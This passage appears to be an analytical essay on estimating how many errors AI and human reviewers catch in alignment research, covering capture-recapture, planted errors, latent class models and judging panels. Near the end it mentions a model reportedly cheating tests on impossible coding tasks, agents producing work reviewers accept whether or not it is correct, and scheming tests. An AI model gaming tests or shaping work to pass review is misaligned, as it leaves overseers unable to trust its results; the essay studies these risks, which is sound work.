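With both precision and recall, we can estimate how many errors an ordinary paper contains. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper:

1. About 83.2% of the flags are real, so the checker finds 4.66 × 0.832 ≈ 3.88 real mistakes per paper.
2. If these are 60% of all the mistakes, the total is 3.88 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5.
3. The checker therefore misses about 2.6 mistakes per paper.

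The second step assumes that published mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones. Nobody knows whether they are, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Checker's recall on published mistakes | Estimated mistakes per paper |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8 |
| 60% | 6.5 |
| 30% | 12.9 |
| 10% | 38.8 |

Published mistakes are probably harder to find than planted ones, because authors and reviewers have already removed many of the easy ones. A planted mistake may also conflict with the rest of the paper, which was written around the correct version. If someone changes a sample size in one paragraph, a reviewer can notice that it disagrees with a table. An author who misunderstood something from the start may have written a paper that is consistently wrong. But people who plant mistakes can choose unusually difficult ones, and some of those in the 60% test required specialist mathematics.

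The mixture of mistakes matters much less here. If we divide the checker's finds into its four categories and correct each with its own recall, mathematics counts for less and cross-references for more, but the total changes only from 6.5 to 6.3. Litvak suggests this kind of correction for estimating which errors are common in real papers. If systems catch only 10% of some type, we would assume that there are ten times as many as they found. But as Litvak notes, this fails when no system catches any errors of a type, because any multiple of zero is still zero.

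The estimate also assumes that the precision measured on 60 selected papers applies to all 2,500. If precision were 70%, the total would be 5.4. The estimate covers only what Bianchi and colleagues count as objective mistakes.

### Estimating the total from overlap

The second approach needs no planted errors. It uses the arithmetic of capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and count the marked fish in the next catch.

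Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors in a long manuscript and another finds 50, with 20 in common. The second reviewer has found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, or half. If that reviewer found half of all the errors too, the 50 finds imply a total of 100:

total ≈ (40 × 50) / 20 = 100

Between them the reviewers have found 70, so about 30 remain.

Now suppose the manuscript contains 60 further errors that neither reviewer can see. The reviewers still find 40 and 50 errors, with 20 in common, so the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 160. The second reviewer's recall appears to be 50% but is really 31%. The estimate would be the same with 600 invisible errors, because the formula estimates only the errors that the reviewers had some chance of finding.

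The planted-error studies let us check how serious this problem is for AI reviewers. If systems missed errors independently, we could multiply their miss rates to get the share that all of them would miss. For Litvak's eleven systems, those rates are 29% for the best, 34% for the next, and so on up to 70% for the worst.

| Study | Share all would miss if they missed errors independently | Share all actually missed |
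|---|---|---|
| Litvak, eleven systems | About 0.02% | 7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, six models using OpenAIReview | 0.7% | 16.7% |

Litvak calls the models surprisingly uncorrelated, and combining them raises the catch from 71 to 93, but they are far from independent. Some errors are hard for all of them to find, and an estimate of the total that ignores this will be too low. Running the same model again is an extreme case. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times and found no additional errors by repetition. If a model finds the same 60 errors in two runs, the formula gives 60 × 60 / 60 = 60, as though there were no errors left to find.

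The estimate can also be too high if reviewers look for different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared human reviews of 70 conference papers with the output of three AI systems. On average, the humans commented on about 16 paragraphs per paper and the AI systems on about 22, with 7 in common. The formula gives roughly 49 problem paragraphs per paper, although the humans and AI systems together marked only 31, and many of their comments aren't about errors. The overlap is small partly because the humans wrote most of the comments about novelty and overall contribution, while the AI systems concentrated on technical details.

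False alarms have the same effect. If each reviewer in the first example also flags 20 harmless passages, all different, the lists grow to 60 and 70, the overlap stays at 20, and the estimate rises to 210. Someone has to remove the false alarms before applying the formula, which requires knowing which flags are errors.

Two alignment researchers who learned the same arguments from the same posts are likely to have the same blind spots. Gillen and Harwood, for example, at first found nothing wrong with the natural latents proof either. Reviewers from rival schools may share fewer blind spots, but they will also agree less about what to flag.

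### Planting an overclaim

A researcher only has to know the right percentage to plant a wrong one. Planting an overclaim in an alignment essay is harder, because the researcher needs a passage whose conclusion matches its support, an edit that makes the conclusion stronger than the support justifies, and agreement among readers from different schools of thought that the original was acceptable and the edited version isn't.

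Planted errors in mathematics sometimes meet these conditions. One kind that Nguyen and colleagues describe removes an assumption from a theorem. For example, a continuous function on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive, is bounded. Without the words "on a compact set", the statement is false, because f(x) = x is continuous but unbounded on the whole number line. Thornley found the same fault in statements about coherence that left out completeness. Anyone can confirm this kind of overclaim with a counterexample.

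For errors in prose, their procedure removes many of the doubtful cases. It keeps an edit only if the result contradicts something specific in the paper or has an obvious methodological flaw, and it discards changes to hedging words that don't reverse the conclusion. Replacing "suggests" with "shows" would usually not count, though reviewers of conceptual work often have to judge changes like that. Even after this filtering, some of the ambiguous edits in the hand-checked sample were claims that lacked support but weren't provably wrong. The 83% recall on false claims was therefore measured mostly on overclaims that are unusually easy to establish as errors.

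Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, used errors closer to the ordinary kind. They had a language model alter 133 papers on AI and language processing, for example by turning a correlation into a cause or deleting the conditions on a finding. In one paper, the model changed the claim that a system outperformed certain earlier methods to the claim that it outperformed "all existing models". The model carried each change through the text so that reviewers couldn't catch it just by comparing two sentences. Dycke and Gurevych also made harmless edits, such as switching between American and British spelling, to see how much reviews vary when a paper's reasoning is unchanged.

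None of the AI reviewers gave the flawed versions significantly more critical reviews than the harmless ones. The reviewers used older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, so newer ones may do better. The study measured the tone, focus and score of the reviews, but not whether they mentioned the planted flaw, so it doesn't give a recall figure.

Its results for human readers are more relevant to alignment. Three researchers in the field checked a sample of the edits, and overall they judged that 90% made the paper less sound. But when they judged the same edits, their agreement on this question was only 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing about 60% of the time. They disagreed partly because some edits inserted the word "significant", which some readers take as a statistical claim and others as ordinary emphasis. These specialists were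 judging experimental papers in their own field, with the edits highlighted, so readers of an essay about future AI systems would probably agree even less.

An AI reviewer can miss a planted overclaim and even score the paper higher because of it. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers added sentences to an article's abstract and conclusion that praised its contribution but gave no data. The AI reviewer then gave the article higher scores. The experiment used only one article.

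Overclaiming is also a matter of degree. *RIGOURATE* (2026) describes a system that scores each claim by how far its wording exceeds the evidence. Recall then depends on how overstated a claim must be to count as an error. Suppose ten claims in an essay are at least slightly overstated, four of them badly, and a reviewer flags exactly those four. Their recall is 100% if only bad overstatement counts as an error, and 40% if any overstatement does.

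Someone planting errors could use this by widening a claim in steps. The original might conclude from tests of five models that the next size up will probably behave honestly. One version could drop "probably", another could extend the claim to the next three sizes, and a third could extend it to every future model. Readers from rival schools would first say which versions go too far, and a version would count as an error only if nearly all of these readers rejected it. Other reviewers would then each read one version of the essay, with some getting the original. If 70% of those who read an altered version object to the changed sentence, but 50% of those who read the original object to the sentence as first written, the planted flaw accounts for only 20 points of the apparent recall.

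### Planting an equivocation

To plant an equivocation, a researcher could run the substitution test backwards. The starting text would use two terms and connect them with a supported premise:

1. Our model is truthful.
2. In our tests, truthful models also revealed secrets without being asked.
3. So our model probably reveals its secrets.

The person planting the error replaces both "truthful" and "reveals its secrets" with "honest" and deletes the second premise, leaving a paragraph that reads smoothly and in which an honest model hides nothing. That person knows which meaning each "honest" has, so nobody has to reconstruct what an author meant years ago, as people did in the dispute over Barnett's argument.

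Neither the thirteen error types that Nguyen and colleagues list nor Dycke and Gurevych's edits include this error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects flawed arguments from medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and the constructed language Lojban, but not from alignment essays. For the science questions, Recchia and colleagues told the experts writing flawed solutions that each solution needed a clear, unambiguous first error. Elsewhere in the collection, specialists checked AI-written arguments about law, surgery and Lojban sentence by sentence. They disagreed on about 18% of the sentences, which Recchia and colleagues left out of the scoring. Leaving them out makes sense for a test that needs an answer key, but equivocations would often be among the sentences left out.

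The measured rate also depends on what counts as a catch. An expert who reviewed a sample of the legal arguments recognized 82% of the flawed sentences as flawed, but a model that compared the expert's descriptions with the answer key judged that they described the same flaw in only 59%. If the planted error is an equivocation on "honest", one reviewer might write that the word changes its meaning, another that nobody tested for concealment, and a third that the paragraph is unclear. The second reviewer has found the gap left by the deleted premise and arguably deserves full credit. The third may have noticed the same gap or may just dislike the style.

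A contested framing would be the easiest flaw to insert, since defining alignment as knowing what a system is planning takes only one sentence. But listing that definition as an error in the answer key would show only that the person who inserted it rejects it.

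## Can an error-catching rate mean anything without an agreed truth?

The choice of which objections count as errors can by itself determine which reviewer of conceptual writing scores higher. Suppose a panel of researchers lists 50 checkable errors, such as wrong figures, and 50 conceptual flaws, such as overclaims and unreasonable assumptions, in some alignment essays. Review process A finds 45 of the checkable errors and 5 of the conceptual flaws. Process B finds 20 of the checkable errors and 40 of the conceptual flaws. Neither flags anything else.

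A panel from a rival school then decides that 30 of the 50 conceptual flaws aren't flaws. Process B had flagged all 30, and process A had flagged none.

| What counts as an error | Process A finds | Process B finds |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable errors only | 45 of 50, or 90% | 20 of 50, or 40% |
| Everything on the first panel's list | 50 of 100, or 50% | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| Everything the rival panel accepts | 50 of 70, or 71% | 30 of 70, or 43% |

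Process B also has 30 false alarms by the rival panel's standard, so its precision drops from 100% to 50%. Yet both processes flagged the same passages in every row.

The rival panel rejected 30 flaws, but 11 would have been enough to reverse the ranking if only B had flagged them, because B leads by ten on the first panel's list. The ranking also depends on the choice of essays. If each process kept its success rate on each kind of flaw, A would find more flaws than B in any collection where fewer than about 42% were conceptual. A would therefore tend to win on technical papers and B on essays about strategy.

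Ordinary journals have a similar problem. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) examines ten criteria from thirteen sets of review guidelines and concludes that only a few have fairly reliable ground truth when editors must decide. Calculating an error-catching rate for conceptual flaws requires a substitute for ground truth, usually a panel's verdict, the author's admission, a later result or a statistical model.

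### A panel's verdict

Discussion removes many careless disagreements, as it did when Cooper and colleagues' raters compared their scores. But a final verdict can hide how much the panel disagreed beforehand. In *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026), two judges assessed criticisms of papers. Their agreement was 0.74 on whether a criticism was valid and only 0.52 on whether it mattered. About 30% of the criticisms needed a third decision. Each criticism's final label doesn't show whether it was one of these, so the researchers kept the original judgements to let other people check.

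Panels can reduce disagreement by judging different aspects of a criticism separately. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A panel that does this for an alignment essay might agree that the author left out a premise and disagree only about how much the omission matters.

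*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes a still narrower test for complaints that a paper leaves something out. An AI checker may call such a complaint refuted only if it can quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper as evidence. It may call the complaint valid only after searching for at least three relevant terms. It must ignore whether the complaint is important or fair. A checker like this could confirm that the abstract of Turner and colleagues' paper on power doesn't mention that learned policies are rarely optimal, but people would still have to decide whether the abstract should mention it.

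A panel can therefore establish that a criticism survives its members' scrutiny, but not that their shared assumptions are right. This is why the rival panel in the example could reach a different verdict without anyone being careless.

### The author's admission

Authors usually have something to lose by admitting an error, so an admission is good evidence of one. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, used papers whose authors had withdrawn them from an online archive and explained why. They started with 6,018 candidates and dropped those whose withdrawal notes mentioned only "some mistakes" or described errors that nobody could find from the manuscript alone, such as bugs in code. This left 1,225 papers, about half in mathematics and a quarter in physics.

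They then had AI systems list up to five critical problems in each of 245 papers, and used two AI judges to check whether any matched the author's note. OpenAI's o3 model found the admitted error in 80.4% of the papers according to one judge and 50.2% according to the other. In one case, a checker reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, while the author's note mentioned an error in equation 13. The more lenient judge described it as "extremely likely" that these were the same equation. The measured rate therefore differed by 30 percentage points between the judges, even though the authors had described their errors in writing.

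An author's refusal to admit an error is much harder to interpret. The graduate students who tested *PaperDoctor* (2026), an AI tool for reviewing unfinished papers, judged 1,299 of its comments on their own work. They rejected 18% of the comments marked as warnings and 25% of those marked as errors. Their verdicts alone can't show whether the tool was wrong more often when it marked something as an error or the students were more defensive about the more serious charge.

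Authors who do admit an error may not list everything it affects. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which relies on authors' acknowledgements and retraction notices, warns that some true errors may be missing from its answer key. If a reviewer finds one of these errors, it counts as a false alarm.

In conceptual work, an author's admission settles some kinds of flaw better than others. Wentworth knew what his theorem covered, so his concession that he had claimed too much for it left little to dispute. But when Turner gave up the assumption that trained systems pursue reward, he reported a change in his judgement. Researchers aren't making an error just because they still find the assumption useful.

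### What later results can settle

A later proof or experiment can provide ground truth that reviewers lacked. But it often settles whether a conclusion was true, while a reviewer may have objected only to the argument for it. In the natural latents dispute, the proof of August 2026 showed that the larger theorem was true. A reviewer who had called the theorem false would have been wrong, but one who said in September 2025 that the earlier proof was invalid would still have been right. Scoring both fairly requires a record of exactly what each claimed.

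The questions that later results settle also aren't a random sample. Researchers could eventually test some ideas about deceptive alignment because those ideas made predictions about models that companies went on to build. Reviewers who did well on these questions might do worse on questions that stay untestable, which are the ones where we need a substitute for later results.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid waiting. One is to give an AI system the notes and code from partway through finished research projects whose results it hasn't seen, and test how well it continues the work. The other is to use questions that an expert can judge easily but a non-expert can't. The expert's answer serves as ground truth, and researchers measure whether a method of review helps non-experts reach it. Both produce a real score, but on questions that differ from the unsettled ones in alignment.

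### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Statisticians have a way to estimate how accurate reviewers are without any answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for patient records, in which different observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Applied to reviewers who mark passages as flawed or sound, it works roughly like this:

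1. Guess which passages are flawed, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as true, and calculate how often each reviewer flags flawed passages and how often each flags sound ones.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each passage is flawed, giving more weight to the reviewers who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

This is called a latent class model, because it sorts the passages into classes that nobody observes directly.

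*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two reviewers' accuracy can be estimated from how they agree and disagree if both read two sets of texts, one with more flaws than the other. The six unknowns are the share of flawed passages in each set, each reviewer's recall, and each reviewer's false-alarm rate (the share of sound passages that the reviewer flags). In each set, a passage can be flagged by both reviewers, only the first, only the second, or neither. These four shares add up to 100%, so three of them determine the fourth. Two sets therefore supply six independent frequencies, as many as there are unknowns.

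Here is an invented example with 1,000 passages in each set:

| Who flags the passage | Early drafts | Revised essays |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers | 204 | 66 |
| Only the first | 176 | 104 |
| Only the second | 156 | 174 |
| Neither | 464 | 656 |

If p is the share of flawed passages, r₁ and r₂ are the reviewers' recall, and f₁ and f₂ are their false-alarm rates, then

share that both flag = p × r₁ × r₂ + (1 − p) × f₁ × f₂

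Each of the other rows has a similar equation. In one solution, 40% of the passages in the drafts and 10% of those in the revised essays are flawed, the first reviewer has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, and the second has 60% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate. For the drafts, this gives 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.204, which matches the 204 passages in the table.

The method can work well. Hui and Walter applied it to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from a school district and a sanatorium, and estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. The researchers who supplied the sanatorium results had also calculated these rates directly, using 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, and got 3.0% and 3.3%.

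With three reviewers, one set of texts is enough, because there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* recommends three observers for this reason and gives the example of three radiologists.

### Which group contains the errors?

A second solution fits the table of flagged passages equally well. In it, 60% of the passages in the drafts and 90% of those in the revised essays are flawed. The first reviewer has a recall of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 80%, and the second has a recall of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 60%. The two solutions divide the passages into the same two groups but swap the labels "flawed" and "sound".

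The counts fit both solutions equally well. Hui and Walter exclude the second by assuming that the standard test has practical value, meaning that it does better than chance. This is a safe assumption about a tuberculosis test, since doctors have other evidence that it works. It is also reasonable for reviewers looking for wrong percentages. But when two schools disagree about a framing, each may believe that the other's reviewers flag the sound passages and approve the flawed ones. In that case, assuming that one school's reviewers do better than chance means siding with that school.

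*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, which uses the same method, lists three other assumptions: the disease is more common in one population than in the other, each test is equally accurate in both, and the tests err independently. The second is doubtful for essays because authors remove the easiest errors first, so a reviewer who finds 80% of the flaws in early drafts will probably find a smaller share in revised ones.

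The assumption of independence causes the most trouble. It lets us multiply the two reviewers' rates in the equation above. Suppose instead that both reviewers belong to one school and flag every passage that relies on a framing they reject, and nothing else. They always agree, so the method estimates that both have 100% recall and no false alarms. Two reviewers from the rival school, who flag the opposite passages, would get the same perfect score.

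Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes a survey in which something like this seems to have happened. Researchers asked 954 graduates of the University of Maryland three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a bad grade there. A latent class model, using only how well the answers agreed, estimated that 2% of the graduates with a bad grade denied it in reply to the first question. According to the university's records, 26% did. Many of these graduates had presumably forgotten or hidden the bad grade all three times, so their wrong answers agreed.

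Spencer also discusses criminal trials in which both the judge and the jury had reached a view. Two statisticians applied Hui and Walter's method to 411 trials for burglary and car theft. They estimated that judges would wrongly convict 0% of the defendants who should go free, but the standard error was 40 percentage points, so the estimate provided very little information. It was also unclear what "wrongly" meant. If a defendant committed the crime but the prosecution can't prove it, a guilty verdict is factually correct but legally incorrect. Reviewers face the same ambiguity when an author gives a bad argument for a true conclusion.

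Shared errors can be hard to detect and correct from the data alone. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 sets of results from four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. The usual checks identified the right pair only 10–12% of the time, and in 50–65% of cases they pointed to the other two tests, which were independent. The estimated recall of the two related tests was typically about 9 percentage points too high, and occasionally about 40. If the four tests were reviewers, an editor who relied on these checks could suspect the two independent ones of sharing errors.

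These models are still useful for finding a reviewer who is careless or who differs from everyone else, but they can't distinguish whether a view that reviewers share is an insight or a prejudice.

### Errors that reviewers all miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that shared mistakes are a particular danger in alignment. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more alignment research, and people use the results to estimate the probability that the next, more capable system isn't scheming. They think this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work:

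1. Researchers can't safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they measure substitutes, such as its answers in honesty tests.
2. There are no clear criteria for deciding what those measurements imply about the system, and human judgement about it is systematically flawed.
3. Agents that learn from human approval learn to produce work that reviewers accept, whether or not it is correct.
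4. The errors that remain will therefore mostly be ones that reviewers don't notice.

An error-catching rate measured on first drafts can greatly overestimate how much a second review will catch. Suppose a draft contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and a reviewer finds 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, for an overall rate of 50%. After the author corrects these, 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones remain. A second reviewer with the same abilities can expect to find about 9 of the remaining 50, or 18%, and fewer if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

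Bowkis and colleagues add that people can go wrong when they combine papers, even if each paper is sound by its own standards. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. But if they all depend on the same assumption about how AI systems work, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading is 10%. A reviewer who checks the papers one by one may find nothing to flag.

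They expect these problems to be worse for AI-written research than for human research. Copies of one AI system have the same training and may make the same mistakes. Agents can also write more than people have time to read, and they can make mistakes that no human colleague would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

The second step has the weakest support. Bowkis and colleagues cite the history of science, including the nineteenth-century belief in the ether, but physicists did eventually abandon that belief. They reply that physicists could be wrong for decades without serious harm, whereas in alignment people might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous system. That is a good reason to worry about undetected errors, but it doesn't show how common they are.

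There is better evidence for the third step. When given an impossible coding task, Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. But people know this figure because they can detect the cheating. It shows that a model may aim to pass a check instead of doing the work, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers accept a bad argument. Human authors also revise their work until reviewers stop objecting, so human and AI research differ only in degree.

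If Bowkis and colleagues are right, we can't measure the problem by asking the same sort of reviewers to look again, because they would find few errors in either good research or well-disguised bad research.

### Can checkable research help with the rest?

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He agrees that people have a weak record of judging conceptual research, but thinks they judge experimental alignment research about as well as they judge biology or physics. AI systems could therefore do a lot of experimental work that people can check, and some of that work could improve how people evaluate other alignment research.

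He distinguishes two ways to evaluate a piece of work. You can examine the work itself, or you can examine the process that produced it, as when you trust a physics textbook because of what you know about its authors. Experiments can help with both. Researchers can test whether people judge a question better after hearing two AI systems debate it or after splitting it into smaller questions. They can also study whether an AI system that behaves well on tasks people can check still behaves well on tasks they can't, and examine its internals for signs of deception.

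Carlsmith admits that these experiments are harder to run on questions with little ground truth, such as those in philosophy. He doubts that a crowd of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however cleverly somebody divided up the task. He also notes that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so anyone aiming to match the best human work faces the question "according to who?"

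Bowkis and colleagues also regard these methods as the leading candidates, so the two sides largely agree about what to try. They disagree more about how far the results will generalize. Bowkis and colleagues argue that you can only know whether a skill transfers from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones by measuring it on the uncheckable ones, which nobody can do. An AI system might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests extremely well, but this won't help anyone detect dishonesty if the tests don't measure it.

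They also find fuzzy judgements within the experimental work that Carlsmith considers fairly easy to evaluate. Someone who tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to interpret what the model does and how to present the results. Carlsmith accepts part of this, since he says combining many experiments into one estimate of risk is partly a conceptual task. But he is cautiously optimistic that building AI systems that can do alignment research as well as the best humans won't require much AI help with conceptual research.

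In the example of the two review processes, A catches more than twice as many checkable errors as B but, on the first panel's count, finds only 5 conceptual flaws to B's 40. Someone who had measured only checkable errors might have expected A's advantage to transfer to conceptual flaws. We don't know whether the two skills go together in real reviewers. Researchers could test this in fields where experts can already identify the bad arguments, by checking whether the reviewers who find the most wrong figures also find the most bad arguments.

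Such experiments would be more convincing when they show that a method fails. If a kind of debate leaves non-experts persuaded by arguments that any expert can refute, there is little reason to rely on it where nobody is an expert. A method that succeeds in ten other fields deserves some trust in alignment too, and Carlsmith is right that this would be real progress. But its success rate in alignment could differ from its rate in those fields, and would still be unknown.

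### Three positions on what to report

One position is to publish error-catching rates only for checkable errors. The Alignment Journal makes a similar distinction in its plans for AI assistance. It is developing a system to flag significant problems that editors can check for themselves before they send a paper to reviewers. If the system proves accurate, the Journal may let it automatically return papers to their authors, who could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism. The Journal expects AI to be much less help with disputes about a paper's importance, which often come down to "taste".

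The Journal counts a wide range of problems as checkable, including mathematical mistakes, unreliable inferences and failures to address standard counterarguments. A problem qualifies if someone could quote a paragraph or two, explain what is wrong and "have an editor confidently agree". Many overclaims and equivocations would qualify. But editors from rival schools may be confident about different things, so what counts as checkable also depends partly on who is judging.

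Other people can confirm a rate for checkable errors. But a journal that chose process A for its 90% rate would give up 35 of the conceptual flaws on the first panel's list. People are also likely to shorten "90% of checkable errors" to "90% of errors" when they repeat the figure.

Another option is to report rates relative to a named panel. "Process B found 60% of the flaws that this panel accepts" remains true whatever a rival panel thinks. The rival panel can publish its own figure of 43%, and the gap shows readers how much the rate depends on the choice of judges. However, whoever picks the panel can influence the result, and in a small field the organizers may struggle to find competent judges who don't already agree with one another. It helps to name the judges and include people who reject the reviewers' framing.

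The third position is to give no rate for conceptual work. The reviewer abstracts at the ODYSSEY conference worked roughly this way. Readers of such an abstract can judge each objection for themselves, which they can't do with a percentage. But editors still have to choose reviewers, and AI companies have to decide how much to rely on automated review. Without figures, they will go by reputation and impressions, and nobody will be able to check a claim that a review process is thorough.

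Each position suits a different kind of flaw. Ordinary recall works for checkable errors. A rate relative to a named panel is useful for overclaims and equivocations, which informed people often recognize once someone points them out. For contested framings, a list of objections and who holds them is better than a rate, because a rate would mostly measure how far the reviewers and judges belong to the same school. Combining all three into one number is the least informative choice.

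### What an informative report would contain

For the two processes, a report could give these figures:

| Kind of flaw | Number | Process A finds | Process B finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable errors | 50 | 45 (90%) | 20 (40%) |
| Conceptual flaws that both panels accept | 20 | 5 (25%) | 10 (50%) |
| Conceptual flaws that only the first panel accepts | 30 | 0 | 30 |

This resolves much of the apparent conflict. A is better at finding checkable errors. B finds twice as many of the conceptual flaws that both panels accept, so its advantage there doesn't depend on which panel is right. Thirty of B's comments, half its total, are in dispute, and an editor can decide whether they are worth an author's time.

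The report should also explain where the list of flaws came from. Together, the two processes flagged at most 45 of the 50 conceptual flaws, so the first panel must have found at least five on its own. If the two processes had flagged no conceptual flaw in common and the panel had judged only what they flagged, the list would have had 45 entries and B's recall on conceptual flaws would have been 89% instead of 80%. Readers need to know how hard the judges looked for flaws that neither process had found.

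False alarms need their own figures, which Litvak's study didn't include. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested each reviewing system on 45 altered and 15 unaltered copies of papers in each of two fields, astrophysics and machine learning, and then judged which complaints about the unaltered copies were false alarms. Nobody can certify that a conceptual essay is free of flaws, so a report on such essays would have to give the share of flagged passages that the judges rejected and the share they left undecided.

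Reports should say who decided whether a reviewer had caught an error, and by what rule, since this choice moved o3's rate from 50% to 80%. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* names its judges, three AI models from different companies, and gives their votes, which were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions about whether a review had caught a planted error. But about 35% of the planted errors went to one of the judges for a second look with the full paper, mostly because the panel was unsure rather than split. The 93.5% figure alone therefore makes these decisions look easier than they were. A panel that also has to decide whether something is an error at all will probably agree less often.

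Judges should record their votes before discussing them, and the report should give both the first and final votes. If six judges split three to three at first and end up unanimous, readers may want to know why some changed their minds.

Even sorting flaws by kind requires some judgement. Human checkers found that Bianchi and colleagues' software was 84% accurate at sorting mistakes into mathematics, text, tables and cross-references, and those categories are much clearer than "overclaim" and "equivocation". When a flaw fits either category, as one did in the argument about the honest model, a report could count it once, note that the judges disagreed about its kind, and show how the rates would change if it moved to the other category.
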